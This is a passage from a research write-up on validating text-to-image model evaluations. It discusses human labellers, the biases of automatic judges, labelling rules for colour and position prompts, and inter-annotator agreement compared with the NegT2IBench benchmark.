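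Bhatnagar decided to run the first check after seeing the automatic judges disagree, and its result is no longer significant after a correction for related tests. The second check followed a plan fixed in advance and found a clearer lead of 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 11.1. But it used the same 398 prompts, and 140 of its 398 best-of-16 pictures had already appeared in the first check.

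The judges' error rates are estimated from even fewer pictures. In the first check, people found 96 of the trained model's pictures wrong, and the vision-language judge passed 18 of them. In the second check, it passed only 6 of 89 such pictures. The vision-language judge's bias towards best-of-16 is clear in both checks, but the size of the bias is uncertain. The detector judge's bias is even less certain. Averaged over both checks, the detector judge overstated the trained model's lead by 4.5 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 8.4.

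Two researchers who work on vision-language models made nearly all the labels in the three checks, and most pictures have only one label. The two agreed on 98 of 100 pictures in the first check, but people with similar training may judge pictures in similar ways. None of the labellers was an author or knew the hypotheses. A third labeller tried to guess which model had made each of 48 pictures and got 20 right, no better than chance, so the labellers probably could not tell which model had made a picture.

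The tie at 79.1% between eight pictures from the original model and one from the trained model is weaker evidence than the other human results. Labellers viewed the original model's pictures one at a time until they accepted one or had rejected all eight, but they judged only one picture from the trained model. If a labeller wrongly accepts 2% of bad pictures, the chance of accepting at least one of eight bad pictures is about 15%. Such mistakes favour the original model, though they could hardly close its 40-point deficit on position prompts.

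Some pictures have no obvious right answer. When two labellers checked the prompts that only one model could solve, they disagreed on 46 of 407 pictures, mostly over colours. One labeller had passed some slices of watermelon as pink and failed others. Bhatnagar then wrote rules for such cases: a cut fruit is judged by the colour of its flesh, a traffic light is judged by the colour of its housing, and a pizza on a black plate is not a black pizza. Counts include partly hidden objects but not reflections. Under these rules, the number of prompts that only the original model solved rose from 3 to 5, while the number that only the trained model solved stayed at 20. The labellers also agreed more often, but they knew they were looking at disputed pictures.

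Studies use different rules for judging the position of objects. Kamath and colleagues told annotators that a backpack behind and to the left of a sandwich counts as left of it. Bhatnagar's rules require one object to be beside the other, not in front of it or inside it. Human scores for position prompts therefore depend partly on the instructions, and scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

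Annotators disagree more on harder prompts. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tests whether generators understand negation, and 36 annotators gave three labels to each of 600 pictures. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.66, compared with 0.95 for Bhatnagar's two main labellers in the first check. NegT2IBench's automatic scorer agreed with the human labels at 0.72, more closely than the annotators agreed with each other. When people disagree this much, a gap between a scorer and the human labels may be due to errors in either.
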